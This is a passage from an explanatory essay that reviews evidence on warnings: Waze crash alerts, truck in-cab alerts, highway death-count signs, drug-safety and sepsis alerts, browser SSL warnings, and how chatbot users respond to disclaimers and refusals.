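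Ryder and colleagues think their test probably understates the benefit, because professional drivers have less to improve than ordinary ones. This is possible, and professionals who spend four hours a day on the road may also know the dangerous junctions already, so they would learn nothing new from a warning. Only a test with ordinary drivers can show how much either factor matters.

### How Waze rations its crash alerts

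In November 2023, the navigation app Waze made such warnings available to millions of ordinary drivers when it began alerting them to roads with a history of crashes (Morris, 2023, *Waze's traffic app will now warn you*). Waze combines users' crash reports with facts about the route, such as its usual traffic, its elevation and whether it is a highway or a local road. The alerts also vary with the time of day, the day of the week and current conditions.

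Waze deliberately shows few alerts about crash-prone roads. According to its help page, *Get alerts on roads with a history of crashes*, drivers may get no alert on roads they use often. If a route includes several crash-prone roads, drivers see alerts only for the most critical ones, and one alert may cover several roads in the same area.

This should limit distraction and habituation. But it also means drivers can't learn much from the absence of an alert. The road may be safe, dangerous but familiar to the driver, or less dangerous than another road on the route, or nobody may have reported the crashes there. Waze warns users only on its help page that a road without an alert may still have a history of crashes.

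If Ryder and colleagues are right that drivers learn from repeated warnings at the same place, Waze is leaving out the warnings that would help most. If drivers improved only because they became familiar with the road, Waze loses no benefit by leaving those warnings out, and drivers on unfamiliar roads are the right people to warn. Waze could test which explanation is right by randomly varying which drivers see repeated alerts and comparing how they drive.

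The alert is brief. Government Technology gives the example "History of crashes – next 1 mi", with no mention of whether the danger is an intersection, pedestrians or something else. A driver who reads this can slow down or pay more attention but doesn't know what to look for. Ryder and colleagues cite a field experiment near an arched bridge in which telling drivers what had caused the accidents there helped them more than describing the road. They also cite simulator work in which more specific warnings hardly changed behaviour, although drivers liked them better. Adding the reason to the alert might therefore help, but this is unsettled, and a longer message takes longer to read.

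Waze's announcement gives no evidence that the alerts change how people drive, and there doesn't seem to be a published evaluation. The company has the location data to measure whether drivers slow down. But a before-and-after comparison wouldn't be enough to show that the alerts were the cause, because they appear when and where conditions are worst, and drivers may slow down for those conditions anyway.

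### Curves and traffic queues

A warning can also tell a driver to act immediately. Researchers in Minnesota tested a phone app that showed a sign before a curve and, if the driver was going too fast, turned the sign red and played a spoken instruction to slow down. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Speed Warning System Tested in Minnesota Reduces Vehicle Speed* (2021), 24 drivers approached curves 8 to 10% more slowly with the app than without it. They reported no significant increase in mental effort when the warning left them enough distance to brake.

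This effect was larger and quicker than any in the Swiss study. The Minnesota warning applied to the driver's current speed, while the Swiss warning appeared however carefully someone was driving. But the Minnesota drivers were on a closed test track, made six drives, four of them with the app, and knew that researchers were watching how they responded to it. The test shows that people can follow the instruction, but not whether they would keep doing so on their normal commute.

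Drivewyze, a company that sells software for truck cabs, sends similar alerts to truck drivers in several American states when traffic data indicate congestion or a sudden slowdown ahead on the highway. The company also supplied the data for the studies below, but university and state researchers analyzed them.

Bullock, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Do In-Vehicle Alerts Work?*, looked at about 3,000 alerts in Ohio. They found that 22% of trucks had slowed by at least 5 mph half a minute after an alert about a sudden slowdown. Desai, Saldivar-Carranza and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of In-Cab Alerts on Connected Truck Speed Reductions in Indiana*, analysed 14,585 alerts and got similar results:

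| | Congestion alerts | Sudden-slowdown alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed by at least 5 mph after 30 seconds | 15% | 21% |
| Highest share slowed by at least 5 mph within five minutes | 80–85% | About 55% |
| Already travelling at 45 mph or less when the alert came | 8.1% | 8.3% |

The 80–85% can't be read as the share of drivers who obeyed the alert, because a truck approaching a queue has to slow down whether or not its driver saw one. The figures after 30 seconds are more informative because most trucks hadn't yet reached the slow traffic, but some of those drivers may have been reacting to brake lights ahead. Neither analysis compared these trucks with similar trucks that got no alert at the same place and time.

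Many of the alerts about sudden slowdowns may also have been unnecessary. In Indiana, 43% of the trucks that received one never dropped below 45 mph in the following minutes. Desai and colleagues suggest that some of these alerts were for mild slowdowns and others were false alarms. Drivers would have been right not to brake in those cases, so the share of trucks that slow down isn't a good measure of how well drivers use the alerts.

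*Evaluation of A Truck In-Cab Alert System* (Goodall and Lan, 2025), a study of the same system by Virginia's transport researchers, reached a more cautious conclusion. It found that over 91% of trucks kept their speed in the first ten seconds after an alert. Trucks slowed more later on, most often those already travelling at 50 to 55 mph. Goodall and Lan note that these trucks were probably in denser traffic, so the drivers may have been responding to the vehicles around them rather than to the alert.

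The alerts could still be worth their cost. Virginia pays about $228,000 a year for them, and Goodall and Lan calculate that preventing one injury crash every 17 months would cover this. But a benefit that small would be very hard to detect in speed records.

Crash counts would be better evidence than speeds. The Ohio Department of Transportation sponsored a study that compared crashes before and after the state introduced the alerts. Drivewyze's *New Academic Study Finds 29% Reduction In Crashes*, a company press release, reports that a Cleveland State University study, apparently the same one, found 29% fewer secondary crashes involving trucks. (A secondary crash is one that happens in the traffic jam or confusion after an earlier crash.)

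That figure seems too large to be the effect of the alerts alone. In the Ohio study's survey, about 28% of truck drivers used Drivewyze. If the 29% covers all trucks in the state, the alerts would have had to prevent every secondary crash among their users to come close to it. A smaller effect could explain it only if those users had unusually many crashes or their slowing down also protected the vehicles behind them. In Virginia, the alerts reached only 6 to 12% of commercial vehicles. Something else probably changed in Ohio between the two periods, such as the amount of traffic.

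A trial with a comparison group would give stronger evidence than another before-and-after study. California has been running such a trial of alerts about active roadworks, measuring hard braking as well as speed (Hacker, 2025).

### Death counts on highway signs

The studies so far do not settle how much the warnings help, but none suggests that they do harm. There is evidence of harm from a much blunter message, the number of people killed on a state's roads so far that year. Many American states have displayed this number on electronic highway signs, hoping to shock drivers into taking more care.

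*Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (Hall and Madsen, 2020) found that road signs displaying the death count increased crashes. *Science* published a revised version of the working paper in 2022. From August 2012, Texas displayed the count only in the week before its transport department's monthly board meeting, so the study could compare the same stretch of road, in the same month and at the same hour and day of the week, with and without the message. It used records from 880 signs and all crashes in the state from 2010 to 2017.

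The Volokh Conspiracy's *Do Electronic Signs Displaying Number of Traffic Fatalities Actually Cause More Crashes?* reproduces the main results from *Science*. In campaign weeks, when signs were supposed to display the number of traffic deaths, there were 1.35% more crashes over the 10 km after a sign. Some signs didn't display the count all week because traffic engineers also needed them for other messages. Adjusting for this, Hall and Madsen estimate that displaying the count raised crashes by 4.5%. They compare this to raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 mph, and estimate that the campaign caused 2,600 extra crashes and 16 deaths a year in Texas.

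Hall and Madsen tested whether the weeks before board meetings differed from other weeks for some unrelated reason. They looked at pre-meeting weeks from before the campaign began, and at stretches of road that drivers reach before the sign.

Hall and Madsen think crashes increase because the message takes up too much of the driver's attention. A driver thinking about 1,237 deaths may react more slowly when the car in front brakes. If so, a more shocking number should do more harm, and their own summary in TheScienceBreaker, *The Dark Side of Nudges*, reports larger increases in crashes when the death count was higher. Crashes also rose more on complex stretches of road, where drivers have less attention to spare. The death count climbs during the year, so its effect is hard to separate completely from the season's, but the two patterns together fit distraction well.

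*Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, a page about the project from the University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies, reports no evidence that drivers were more careful after they had passed the sign. Crashes rose across the whole state during campaign weeks, and the effects did not last beyond those weeks.

Jerry Ullman, a traffic engineer who wrote a commentary on the study for *Science*, was not completely convinced. In *New research yields surprises on traffic safety messages* (2022), a podcast from the Michigan Department of Transportation, he called for a similar analysis in another state, because a result from one state could still be due to chance or an unmeasured factor. Earlier research suggested that statistics about deaths hardly change drivers' attitudes, which seems at odds with a large effect on crashes. Ullman thought the amount of information was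 a more likely cause than its grimness. Drivers have about eight seconds at most to read such a sign while also watching the road, and large numbers are hard to take in.

Cardazzi (2021), in *Messaging and Driving*, gives some support to this view. In Virginia records from 2017 to 2020, safety slogans such as "Buckle Up For Safety" were followed by no more crashes than the signs' normal messages, such as travel times. But signs that alternated between two or more screens of text increased crashes nearby by an estimated 1,875 a year. Traffic near them also slowed by 2 to 4%. Drivers may slow down to read the second screen, and those who have to wait for it look away from the road for longer.

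The Virginia study tested slogans rather than death counts, so it doesn't refute the Texas one. In both states, the problem was probably that the messages distracted drivers. On the same podcast, Madsen contrasts the death count with a notice of a crash ahead or a closed lane, which shows drivers what they need to do. Hazard alerts on a phone or dashboard fall between the two. They concern a particular stretch of road, but drivers have to look away from it to read them, and "history of crashes" doesn't specify any action.

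Even the Swiss study can't rule out a small amount of harm. Detecting a 1.35% increase required eight years of crash data from a state with tens of millions of people, so a test with 57 drivers would almost certainly miss an effect of that size in either direction.

### Hospital alerts that doctors override

Drivers may see a death count one week a month, but doctors who prescribe drugs on a computer can see dozens of alerts a day, for instance because two drugs may interact or the patient has an allergy. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed research on these alerts and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of them.

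A doctor can be right to override an alert, for example when a patient has already taken the two drugs together for years without trouble. As the base-rate calculation in the theory section showed, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. The override rate therefore reflects the quality of the alerts as much as the doctors' judgment. Overrides cause harm when a doctor dismisses the rare important alert as quickly as the others.

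Newer alerts use machine learning to predict which patients are becoming seriously ill. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested one widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays. It would have raised an alert in 18% of them, yet it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study didn't measure how doctors responded, but a doctor who got these alerts would soon learn that most were false.

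Doctors responded better to a different sepsis system. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) followed its use at five hospitals for two years. Doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts, though they confirmed only 38% of those they evaluated. When they confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but this is still a correlation, and doctors may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest.

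Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied why doctors stop responding to alerts. In primary care clinics, acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit. It also fell as the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient rose. But the researchers found no sign that doctors stopped responding to a newly introduced alert over the following months.

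Habituation alone does not easily explain this result, because it should have made doctors respond less to a new alert over time. Doctors may instead have had too many reminders to deal with in one visit, or may have judged correctly that a reminder they had already dismissed for a patient was still irrelevant. Changing a warning's appearance might counter habituation, but a doctor who has learned that an alert is usually wrong needs a more accurate one.

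### Browser warnings and repeated exposure

The largest field studies of warnings are of web browsers, because browser makers can count how often people click past a warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about harmful software and fraudulent sites. They clicked through 33% of Firefox's warnings that it couldn't establish a secure connection, and 70% of Chrome's.

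Both browsers warned about the same kind of problem, so design probably explains part of the gap. Firefox required several clicks to continue, while Chrome required one. Firefox could also remember that a user had accepted a site and stop showing the warning there, while Chrome users had to dismiss it on every visit. Chrome users may have grown used to the warning. Repeat visits also raised Chrome's count, because someone who visits a harmless but badly configured site ten times counts as ignoring ten warnings in Chrome and only one in Firefox. The people using each browser may have differed too.

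*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt et al., 2015) gives firmer evidence about design, from an experiment on Chrome users. The researchers rewrote the warning in simpler language, made the safe choice a prominent button, and hid the option to continue behind a link. Nearly 30% more users then chose to stay off the site, but most people still didn't understand the threat. Behavior changed because the safe option was easier to take, so this approach works well only when the warning is usually right.

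A chatbot that hides doubtful answers behind an extra click would have the same limitation. It could make people rely less on wrong answers without helping them recognise which answers are wrong, and it would also hide some right answers.

Brain scans support the idea that people stop processing a repeated warning even when they have no reason to distrust it. Anderson and colleagues (2015) found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a browser warning and fell further after that. The drop was smaller when the warning looked different each time. Viewing many warnings in a row in a scanner is unusual, but Vance and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern over three weeks with warnings on people's own phones. People followed the warnings less over time, and the decline was slower when the appearance varied.

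Evidence from driving is mixed on whether warnings lose their effect with repetition. Cardazzi mentions a simulator study by Jamson and Merat in which sign messages helped drivers react to later events, but the benefit shrank as drivers saw more messages. The Swiss drivers, by contrast, braked hard less often at hotspots as they received more warnings. Their growing familiarity with the roads over four weeks could easily have hidden some habituation to the warnings, because familiarity would reduce hard braking while habituation would increase it.

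### What chatbot users do

Chatbot users see some kinds of caution almost as often as doctors see drug alerts. But in the logs that Biswas and Lin studied, users were only slightly more likely to check an answer if it expressed uncertainty.

Stronger signals went with larger differences in how users responded. When an answer contained a disclaimer about its limits, the odds that users checked it rather than accepting it were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that they challenged it were 1.67 times as high. For partial refusals, the figures were 1.83 and 2.09. These results don't show that adding disclaimers would make people check more, because chatbots tend to use disclaimers and refusals on difficult or sensitive subjects, where users might question the answer anyway. A refusal also gives people an obvious reason to object.

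Users' responses also varied by task, which an average across all conversations hides. In conversations about technical problems, uncertain wording was associated with less challenging and slightly more checking. For example, a programmer who reads "this may be a version problem" might ask how to confirm it rather than dispute it. In searches for information, refusals were linked much more strongly to challenges than to checks.

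Users who questioned answers tended to do so repeatedly. Biswas and Lin found that in the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged answers at least 70% of the time. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). This makes sense because code that doesn't run gives users a more immediate reason to complain than a misleading sentence in an essay does.

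Most of the repetition came from differences between conversations, not from one challenge leading to the next. The study doesn't follow people from one conversation to another, so it can't show whether they question chatbots less after months of use. People could take that long to get used to hedges.

Many answers also gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3% included a web address. The researchers estimate that a third of the phrases their software flagged as appeals to authority were false positives. After correcting for this, about 16 answers still appealed to authority for every one that included a web address. Some chatbots display sources in a separate panel that the saved transcripts may omit. Even so, a phrase like "studies show" may reassure readers without making the claim easier to verify.

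The biggest gap in these records is that they don't show whether someone clicked a source, searched the web or asked a colleague. A user who spends ten minutes verifying an answer and then continues the conversation counts as having accepted it. One who finds an error and comes back with a correction counts as having challenged it. One who finds an error and leaves doesn't appear, because the study includes only answers that got a reply.

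This could make a successful warning look like a failure. Suppose that 100 users see an answer without a warning, and 15 of them ask the chatbot "Are you sure?" while 10 others search the web. With a warning, five ask the chatbot and 40 search the web, and most of those who search come back satisfied. Four times as many users consult an independent source, but the transcripts show two-thirds less checking. These numbers are invented, but respondents to Warren, Eser and colleagues' survey said that they looked online more often than they asked a chatbot how confident it was.

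The users in the logs may also not be typical. One of the two collections contains conversations that users chose to share publicly, and people may prefer to share those in which they caught the chatbot in a mistake. Users in that collection questioned answers somewhat more often (30.3%) than users in the other collection, who had agreed to have their conversations recorded (25.2%).

Researchers also can't use the logs to measure the effect of the permanent notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes", because it appears outside the answers on every screen, so there are no comparable conversations without it. In the experiments described earlier, fixed reminders had weak and mixed effects. A company could measure the effect in real use by removing the notice for a random group of users, or by showing it only beside answers it judges likely to be wrong, based on its own tests. It would also have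 to record whether people opened the sources, and ask some of them what they did after closing the chat.
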